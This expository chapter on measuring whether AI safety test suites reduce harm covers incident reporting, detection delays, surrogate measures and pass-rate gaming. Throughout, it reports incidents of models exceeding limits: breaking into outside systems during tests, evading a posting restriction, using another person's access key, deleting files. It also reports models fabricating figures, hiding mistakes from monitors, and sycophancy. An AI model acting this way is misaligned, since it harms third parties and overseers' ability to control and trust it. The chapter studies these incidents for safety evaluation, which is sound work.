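| From intrusion to discovery | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to report | About 3 days | At least 29 days |

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to discover its earliest intrusion, but much quicker to report it. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken far too long. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An evaluator need not wait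 for such checks to finish before counting a failure. A developer can record a suspected failure on the day it finds it, mark it as provisional and remove it later if it proves to be a false alarm.

The public record had the same gap. The AI Incident Database dates the intrusion to 18 June, the date outside Australia, but the government did not announce it until 24 September. A count of June's incidents made in August would have missed it.

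Counts from OpenAI's wider review were still rising months after the events. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models' activity might have affected them, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the number passed 100 in October, while OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data. The review covered past activity, so the increase does not mean that the models were behaving worse in October. OpenAI began with the cases that seemed most harmful, such as those in which a model might have bypassed security controls. In that order, the count of serious cases nears completion before the count of minor ones, so scaling both up by the same factor would overstate the number of serious ones.

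A developer also cannot use the delays from these reviews to correct later counts, because both companies started looking in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. If that intrusion had happened in October, Anthropic might have found its April intrusions three months later than it did, even though the April intrusions would have been the same. A developer can use a delay to correct counts only when it comes from a routine repeated for every release.

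Finding old failures also depends on keeping records. A commentary in SC Media recommends that companies testing AI systems keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its network access, and the model and safeguards in use. Otherwise, when someone discovers a fault in the environment months later, nobody may be able to tell which runs it affected, and the logs may no longer exist. Similarly, if a developer follows each release for 40 weeks but deletes conversations with the released model after 12, it will often be unable to confirm the failures that take longest to surface.

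## Collecting incident data and tracing each incident back to the tests

Correcting for delay helps only with failures that somebody eventually reports, and many never reach the developer. An *incident* is a recorded event in which a system in use, or under test, caused harm or nearly did. Incident records have different gaps depending on who collected them and why. Records too incomplete to give a failure rate are still useful, because investigating an incident can reveal why the tests did not prevent it.

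### Where incident records come from

| Source | Mostly catches | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Production monitoring | Known kinds of bad reply or action, often within hours | Harm outside the conversation, and failures the monitor does not look for |
| User reports | Harm that users notice and blame on the model | Harm that users do not recognise, and harm to other people |
| Public incident databases | Dramatic events that make the news | Minor, gradual and private harm |
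| Mandatory reports | Events that meet a legal definition | Everything outside the definition, and whatever the developer has not discovered |

Production monitoring runs automated checks on conversations or actions while people use the system. It can show the developer that a model gave dangerous advice, but not whether anyone followed it. A doctor who treats the resulting injury may not know about the advice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that for most kinds of incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger early, and that developers have the least incentive to report it.

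User reports can fill part of this gap if people have somewhere to send them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some model developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always record what happened. They also studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. Reports of pesticide incidents come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, because no single group sees all the harm. In aviation, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for the regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity, so people have less reason to fear punishment for reporting a mistake.

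Public databases collect incidents mainly from news stories. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. One OECD entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), covers complaints from several developers whose files and databases the model had deleted without permission. Another, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), covers press reports of a research finding that involved no actual harm. An evaluator who counted both entries as failures in use would overstate the number of failures.

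### What developers have to report by law

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages. Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues also say the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

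California's SB 53 applies to a handful of companies developing the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and takes effect in 2027. Neither law requires companies to publish their incident reports.

According to Gomez and colleagues, California counts harm as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or if damage to property exceeds $1 billion. The theft of a model's internal parameters counts only if harm follows. However, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape control, even if nobody has been hurt.

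In the running example, these rules would produce no useful count of severe failure S. If each S failure hurts one person, a developer with 2.5 of them per release would never reach California's threshold. Catastrophic failure C, which hurts 10,000 people, would reach it, but only after it had happened. The EU definition might include some S failures because it covers serious harm to a person's health, but Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable test of what "serious" means.

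They also wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on rules from public health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields, and tested them on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for no response. One of the three concerned allegations that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this incident because the AI had not caused the shooting, although it might have helped someone prevent it.

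The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, and were harder to apply to gradual harm. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would have met the criteria, so Gomez and colleagues had to assess the pattern as a whole. They argue that the EU and California rules would miss such harm because those rules treat incidents one at a time. They propose monitoring the rate continuously and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

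The team tested its own criteria, not the laws, and judged the results itself. The results give examples of what such rules can miss, but no detection rate. Some of the judgements also seem debatable. According to the paper, two cases of gradual harm passed the severity test, but neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

### Why raw counts mislead

A count of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

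recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per unit of use × share of failures recorded.

A test suite is supposed to change only the rate of S. Growth in use and better reporting can each hide an improvement in that rate. If the suite halves the rate while use and the share of incidents recorded both double, the number of recorded incidents still doubles.

Media attention and search effort both affect what share of incidents gets recorded. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which an AI system had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and three summarised wider patterns,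 one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Most of the increase presumably came from those three summaries, so it reflects what organisations disclosed more than how chatbots changed.

Search effort also affects the counts in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents. The collection includes 21 from Anthropic's recent safety documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have looked harder and published more. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

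Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately and comparing their trends. If the share of harm that gets recorded stays constant, it cancels out of the comparison, even if it is unknown. They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where a public incident database can be checked against better records. California requires companies testing them there to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a statistically significant correlation, so reporting delay alone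 does not explain the mismatch.

They then used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" of incidents. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

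Part of this disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the mandatory reports. In the remaining 39 months, the sources agreed about 13 times, which is still weak agreement given that chance would have produced about eight. The database also includes some incidents outside California, and the paper gives the overlap as 85 months although its dates span only 74. Even allowing for these two problems, the database does not look like a usable measure of collisions.

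Abraham and colleagues did use the individual reports in the database to identify when companies began or stopped driving in California. Those events changed the number of miles driven, but an evaluator measuring a test suite's effect needs the rate of incidents per mile. When Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by miles driven, the rate seemed to decline, but chance could easily explain the trend (p = 0.27).

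### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Two incomplete sources of incident reports can be used together to estimate how many incidents both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose users report 40 confirmed failures, the developer's monitor flags 30, and 12 failures appear in both lists. The developer has seen 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12). The monitor flagged 12 of the 40 that users reported, or 30%. If it also flagged 30% of all failures, the total is

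40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

On this estimate, 42 failures went unrecorded. Chance variation in the overlap makes any total from about 65 to 130 plausible.

A simple count of failures can understate an improvement when detection also gets better. Suppose the developer improves its monitor after the new suite arrives. Users now report 20 failures and the monitor flags 30, with 12 in both lists. The number of failures found falls from 58 to 38, or by 34%, while the estimated total halves from 100 to 50 (20 × 30 / 12). The count falls by less because the developer now finds an estimated 76% of failures instead of 58%.

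The calculation assumes that a failure reported by a user is no more likely than any other to trigger the monitor. This is often false, because blatant failures are easier for both to notice. Suppose there are really 200 failures, 50 blatant and 150 subtle:

| Kind of failure | True number | Reported by users | Flagged by monitor | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
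| Subtle | 150 | 10 | 10 | 0.7 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12.7 |

The developer would see almost the same figures as before and estimate a total of about 95 failures, less than half the true number. The many blatant failures in the overlap make the monitor seem better than it is at finding subtle ones. Estimating each kind separately would help, but an expected overlap of 0.7 failures is too small to give a reliable figure. The estimate also excludes failures that neither users nor the monitor could ever notice.

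The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor blocks bad replies before anyone reads them, users can't report them, so the two lists overlap less. If staff recognise only nine of the 12 shared failures as matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. False alarms in either list would also raise it, so the developer should confirm each failure before counting it.

S failures are too rare for this method to work within a single release. The developer could pool data from many releases, or apply the method to failures of all severities to judge how complete its records are. In the second case, the developer should not assume that S failures go unrecorded at the same rate as failures overall.

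A developer may also have missed whole kinds of failure. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations and find six kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 6 in 10,000.

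*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of meeting a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until it is low enough. The basic method requires test conversations that resemble real use and reviewers who recognise every failure, although Li and colleagues have extended it to relax both conditions. The bound does not measure how severe a new failure would be.

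### Tracing an incident back to the tests

For each incident, the evaluator should ask four things: whether the suite tested for this kind of failure, whether the test passed, whether anyone overruled a warning, and whether the failure can be reproduced now. The answers locate the step that went wrong:

| What the records show | Where prevention broke down | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No test covered this kind of failure | Choice of tests | Add a test, and give the suite a new version number |
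| A relevant test passed | Quality of the test | Repeat it more often, vary the conditions and check the grading |
| A test or a person gave a warning, but the release went ahead | Decision to release | Record who decided and what evidence they relied on |
| A test failed and engineers changed the model, but the failure still reached users | Repair | Test the repair on many variations of the original case |

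People who did not write the tests or approve the release should do this classification. Otherwise, someone could decide in hindsight that a test for rude replies was a test for emotional manipulation. The evaluator should also look beyond the test results, since a warning may appear only in a chat message or a tester's notes.

To reproduce a failure, the evaluator reruns the original conversation on the model that failed, with the same instructions and filters, and then on the current model. Each model needs many attempts because a rare failure is easy to miss. If the old model gives the dangerous reply once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who runs it 3,000 times still has about a 5% chance of never seeing that reply. If the old model fails three times in 3,000 attempts and the new one never does, the repair may have worked, but a difference this small could be chance. If neither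 model fails, the evaluator has learned little about the repair.

After tracing many incidents, the developer can see where to focus its effort. Suppose that of 20 incidents, nine involved failures that no test covered, six involved failures that a relevant test missed, and five happened after someone overruled a warning. Better tests might have prevented 15 of these incidents, but probably not the other five. These proportions don't measure how effective the suite is, because they leave out the failures it prevented.

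OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar process for a model designed to work unaided for long periods. Problems appeared while staff were using the model internally. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles, so tests that were adequate for them had not covered this behaviour.

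OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The company notes that a replay may not produce the same bad action, because of randomness and because it cannot recreate the original conditions perfectly. OpenAI knew about these cases when it built the safeguards, so the replay probably overstates how well the safeguards will handle new cases.

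### What a single incident can prove

One severe incident gives only a very rough estimate of a failure rate. If C happened once in the first 50 million conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 1 in 2 billion conversations to 1 in 9 million, a roughly 220-fold range.

The same incident could still disprove a specific claim. If a developer claims that its model cannot send a message without the user's approval, one unapproved message disproves the claim. Claims about rates are harder to refute. One S failure in a release would not be surprising at a rate of 1 in 20 million. But one C failure would be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1 in 10 billion, since the chance of seeing any in 50 million conversations would be only 0.5%.

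*Safety performance indicators* are measurements used to check such claims against events in the field. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless-car safety, has promoted them, and they are part of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The developer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The developer also attaches measurements and thresholds to the claims and keeps collecting the measurements after release. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as false and find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

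For a driverless car, one claim might be that it stops for school buses with flashing red lights. Each violation in Austin would count against that claim, although an injury count would have left it out. An ordinary performance measure, such as the average number of miles between crashes, could keep improving while the violations continued.

A language model's safety case might include the claim that no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations about medicines contains advice to stop a prescribed drug without consulting a doctor. Reviewers read 3,000 such conversations, chosen at random, and find nine that do. If the claim were true, they would find three or fewer on average, and the chance of finding nine or more would be about 0.4%. The developer should conclude that the claim is false and go back to the tests that supported it. If the model passed those tests, the developer should examine them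 in the same way as a test that failed to catch the problem behind an incident.

Indicators work only for written claims. An evaluator can't measure a vague claim such as "the model is safe", and a failure that no claim mentions may not cross any threshold, so the developer still has to investigate incidents that fall outside the safety case.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that several kinds of evidence can miss the same problem. OpenAI explained that the automated tests and the user trial had looked good before launch, and that it gave them more weight than some expert testers' unease.

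OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Tests for some other kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, served mostly to track progress.

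The user trial was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had probably contributed to the sycophancy. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them. A larger trial would have given a more precise result but would not have been better at detecting flattery.

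Monitoring after release worked better. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The four questions have fairly clear answers for this incident. The suite did not test for sycophancy, so the good results concerned other behaviour. People had given an imprecise warning, which OpenAI overruled. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block future releases even without exact measurements. It could check the new tests by running them on the withdrawn version, which they should flag, and on the version it replaced, which should mostly pass.

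OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither account estimates how many of them the update harmed, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the incident. The incident does show that good results on automated tests and a favourable user trial were not enough to establish that a change in personality was safe.

### Harm caused by the tests themselves

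Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's models were undergoing cybersecurity tests when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have, because they were meant to find out what the models could do.

One intrusion was enough to refute the safety claim that the test environment kept the models away from outside systems. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these tests. An internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had found. The warning did not reach the people who needed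 it, and nobody seems to have weighed and rejected it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This may be too optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI used the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also built a new test from the incident. In that test, the model's tendency to compromise the test infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. That result supports using production safeguards during testing where possible, though some tests of a model's abilities require removing them.

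An evaluator should subtract any harm caused by testing from the suite's benefit. If a new set of tests prevents five injuries among users but causes one elsewhere, its net benefit is four injuries prevented. The evaluator should calculate separate rates for product failures and testing accidents, because product failures depend on the number of conversations, while testing accidents depend on the number and type of test runs.

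### OpenAI's misalignment reports

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a voluntary scheme. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the scheme alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *Misalignment* here means behaviour that goes against what people intended. In one case, a model that could not find some financial figures used somebody else's access key without permission, then invented the figures.

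The scheme followed criticism of an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

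OpenAI's explanation shows why published incidents cannot be used to count failures. If a company leaves out repeats of a problem it has already described, its reports show how many kinds of failure it has found, but not how often each occurs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that, under the new scheme, staff report incidents to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The number published therefore depends on these leaders' judgement as well as on the models' behaviour. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed safeguards, most of them from internal testing and not known to have caused tangible harm.

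The reports are more useful for tracing incidents back to tests. OpenAI intends to publish them even before it has found a cause or a remedy, so other developers can check whether their own tests cover the same behaviour. Some also give the dates of the event and its discovery. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* lists gaps of 10 and 22 days between the two.

One report includes a rate, which accounts for how much was monitored, unlike the number of published reports. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model sometimes wrote instructions in its working summaries to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour. Mediafax says this happened in 2.15% of the summaries monitored, compared with 0.27% during the training of the later model GPT-6 Astra, which is a fall of 87%.

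The fall does not show that better testing made the model safer. The two training runs may have involved different tasks, and the monitor may have missed more in the later one. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than that of earlier models. That finding is about reasoning rather than summaries, but the evaluator would still need to know how many bad summaries the monitor missed in each run before treating the fall as a real improvement.

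## Using near misses, minor failures and pass rates as stand-ins

Even perfect incident records would contain too few severe failures (S) to show quickly whether the new suite has halved them. Minor failures and near misses are far more common. Suppose each release in the running example also produces 1,000 confirmed minor failures, such as wrong medication advice that happens to harm no one. If these failures occur independently, one release with each suite is enough to detect a 12% fall in them. That takes 16 weeks, whereas detecting a halving of S takes five and a half years. A pass rate is available even sooner, before the release. But these faster measures are useful only if severe harm falls when they improve.

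### What makes a stand-in valid

Medical researchers often have to judge a drug before they can count deaths, so they use a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. The drug's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome, and a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome doesn't guarantee this.

Even if minor and severe failures are strongly correlated across releases, reducing minor failures may not reduce severe ones. For example, long conversations may produce more minor and severe failures than short ones, so releases with many long conversations will have more of both. If the test suite leads engineers to add a filter that catches only minor failures, those will become rarer while severe failures stay as common as before.

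In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions based on it, which for a test suite would be:

- The suite changes how often severe failures happen.
- The suite changes the stand-in.
- The frequency of severe failures depends on the stand-in.
- Once an evaluator knows the stand-in's value, knowing whether a release went through the suite does not help to predict its severe failures.

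The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the stand-in to capture the suite's whole effect on harm. To check it, an evaluator could compare releases that had the same number of minor failures, some tested with the new suite and some without. If severe failures are more common in the releases tested with the suite, the suite has an effect on harm that the count of minor failures does not capture.

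*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". The trial protocol guidance *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important concepts but of limited use in practice. Checking them also requires data on severe failures, which the evaluator lacks. A surrogate that is valid for one treatment may not be valid for another, so minor failures that tracked harm well when the developer added filters may not do so when it adds tests.

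### Drugs that improved the stand-in and raised deaths

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly giving patients a drug or a placebo. It included only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, which were the stand-in for the risk of sudden death.

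After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to one of the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, which summarises medical research. Irregular heart rhythms caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The drugs increased the kind of death doctors had hoped to prevent, and the investigators could not explain why.

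The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also affected the risk of death in some other way. Counting less severe outcomes would not have revealed the danger either, because non-fatal problems such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. OpenAI's use of user ratings to train the sycophantic GPT-4o may be similar.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying the CAST trial's result too widely. The trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack, and doctors later applied the result to patients with other heart conditions without direct evidence. A developer should be equally cautious about applying evidence for or against a stand-in to a different product or kind of repair.

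### Whether minor accidents predict major ones

The idea that minor accidents predict major ones comes from industrial safety. In the 1930s Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes how this ratio came to shape safety policy. Many people took the ratio to mean that preventing enough minor incidents would prevent major ones.

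The ratio of minor failures to S failures does not by itself imply that reducing minor failures will reduce S failures. The running example has 400 minor failures for every S failure (1,000/2.5). If a suite removed half of the minor failures and no S failures, the ratio would fall to 200 to 1.

Critics also doubt the ratio itself. Heinrich's data are no longer available, and his categories were too vague for others to repeat the work. Manuele, whom Yorio and Moore discuss, argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from lesser incidents. Some studies have found that minor and severe accidents have the same causes, while others have found that their causes differ.

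Near misses and minor failures are more likely to share causes with serious accidents when they involve the same hazard. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied cases on Dutch railways in which trains passed a stop signal, and found the same pattern of causes in near misses and accidents. This isn't surprising, since whether such a train hits anything depends partly on what happens to be on the track. A fall on the stairs at a chemical plant is much less likely to share causes with an explosion there. For a language model, harmless mistakes about doses probably predict dangerous ones better than rude replies do.

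Yorio and Moore tested Heinrich's idea using data from more than 25,000 US mines between 2000 and 2012, checking whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next. Mines with more non-fatal incidents were more likely to have a death the following year, and the link was weaker for less severe incidents, as Heinrich's theory would suggest. But the pattern depended on how the researchers grouped injuries by severity. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths the following year, though with significant caveats.

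These results could help an inspector decide which mines to visit. They don't show that preventing minor incidents would prevent deaths, because a badly run mine may have many of both, with different causes.

National figures offer weak evidence that workplace incidents and deaths can follow different trends. *Worker fatalities at 8-year high* (Mehta, 2018) reports that US workplace incidents fell by about 65% between 1993 and 2016, from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 working hours. Yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. The evidence is weak because the incident figure is a rate, while the death figure is a count, which rises when more people are at work. The two comparisons also cover different periods.

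### Converting a fall in minor failures into a fall in harm

An evaluator can still learn something from minor failures by estimating how many severe ones share their causes. Suppose the new suite halves the failures behind the 1,000 minor events, but only 30% of S failures have those causes:

| | Before the suite | With the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures per release | 1,000 | 500 |
| S failures with the same causes | 0.75 | 0.375 |
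| S failures with other causes | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| All S failures | 2.5 | 2.125 |

Severe harm falls by 15% (0.3 × 0.5), not 50%. An evaluator who treated the two as equivalent would report that the suite had halved S, as promised.

The 15% estimate is still useful, because confirming a reduction that small by counting S failures would take about 510 releases, or nearly 80 years. But it is only as accurate as the 30% figure for the share of S failures that have the same causes as minor ones, which has to come from tracing past S failures to their causes. If six of 20 past S failures had those causes, the true share could be from about 12% to 54%, and the fall in S failures from 6% to 27%. Collecting those 20 failures would take more than a year.

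The calculation also assumes that the suite does not affect the other 70% of S failures. If the repairs made those failures 22% more frequent, S would rise overall even though minor failures had halved, much as deaths rose in CAST. Conversely, a suite that halved only the other 70% would cut S by 35% without changing the number of minor failures, and an evaluator looking only at minor failures would wrongly call it useless.

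For catastrophic failure C, there is no such share to estimate, because C has never happened and so nobody has traced its causes.

### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have the same problem with damage to a reactor's core, which is rare and disastrous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each near miss was to end in core damage, instead of treating all near misses as equally serious. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method. The programme grew out of a 1978 recommendation by a review group and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

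The process starts with the event reports that plants must submit. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory keep those that involve, for example, a complicated emergency shutdown, a loss of outside power or a broken safety system. This first screening removes about 85% of the reports. An analyst then does a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions for each remaining event, which is often enough to dismiss it.

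For the remaining events, the analyst uses a risk model of the particular plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and the probability of each step. The analyst adjusts the model to match the event, entering equipment that failed as failed and leaving the rest with its usual chance of failing. If the event disrupted the plant's operation, as a loss of power would, the model gives the probability that core damage would have followed. If a safety system was out of order but the reactor kept running normally, the model gives the extra probability of core damage during the time the system was unavailable.

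The analyst also looks for faults that overlapped. An emergency generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the previous test. If another generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant was much less protected during those five days than either record shows on its own. The analyst then considers whether operators could have restored the failed equipment in time, and varies the uncertain assumptions to see how much the result changes. A second analyst checks the work. If the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant has 30 days to comment.

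An event generally counts as a *precursor* if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In June 1985, the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and then an operator's error cut off the emergency supply. A relief valve also failed to close properly. The operators recovered in time, but the analysis put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100.

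Estimated risk can vary so much between precursors that their number is a poor measure of total risk. In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission screened 165 reports, analysed 24 events and identified ten precursors, one of which had no event report (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025). Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, those two each contributed about 67 times as much as each of the other 72.

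A developer that only counts near misses could misjudge how much a test suite reduces risk. Suppose a release has 100 near misses that each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance. Their estimated risk totals 0.011. A suite that prevents half of the 100 reduces the number of near misses by about 50% but the risk by only 4.5%, while a suite that prevents just the serious one reduces the number by 1% and the risk by 91%.

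The method would suit AI agents better than chatbots, because several safeguards may have to fail before an agent's mistake causes harm. For example, an agent might try to delete a hospital's records and get past a permission filter before an employee notices and cancels the command. If employees miss one such command in 20 and the backups fail once in 100, this near miss had a 1 in 2,000 chance of destroying the records. But if the agent could have deleted the backups too, the chance was closer to 1 in 20.

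The quality of these estimates depends on the model used to make them. Most of the Commission's plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those separately. The Commission has also added earthquakes and high winds to its models since 2017, so the same fault may now get a higher estimate than before. A developer of language models would have less information to build on, since it may not know how often its safeguards fail or whether they tend to fail together. It should use the same assumptions for releases before and after the new suite, and the people who approve releases should not choose those assumptions.

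### How a pass rate stops tracking harm

Developers have more control over the pass rate than over most other stand-ins, because they choose the tests and can train the model to pass them. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, warn that fixed metrics are prone to gaming. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

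Suppose a model fails 100 of a suite's 1,000 prompts. Engineers retrain it on those prompts and similar ones, and it then fails only ten. The pass rate has risen from 90% to 99%, and failures on the suite have fallen by 90%. But the model may have learned to handle particular wordings while keeping the underlying weakness. On 1,000 new prompts about the same dangers, retraining might reduce failures only from 100 to 70, or by 30%.

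A developer can get a similar illusion without training on the tests. If it produces ten versions of a model that all fail 5% of the time and tests each on 1,000 prompts, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 3.9% by luck. Choosing that version makes the model look about a fifth safer than it is.

Tests for faults that engineers fixed long ago also inflate the pass rate as they accumulate. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 tests, its pass rate is 95%. Adding 1,000 old tests that the model passes raises the rate to 97.5%, though the model hasn't changed. Old tests are still useful for catching faults that return, but the developer should report them separately and treat any failure among them as a warning.

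The review by Yu and colleagues suggests that many benchmarks are vulnerable to these problems. Of the 210 it covered, 89% use fixed data, which makes them easier to train against, and 68% test only a single prompt and reply, although people often use models over many turns. Only two test for dangers that nobody had foreseen, and only about a third come with a statement of their blind spots.

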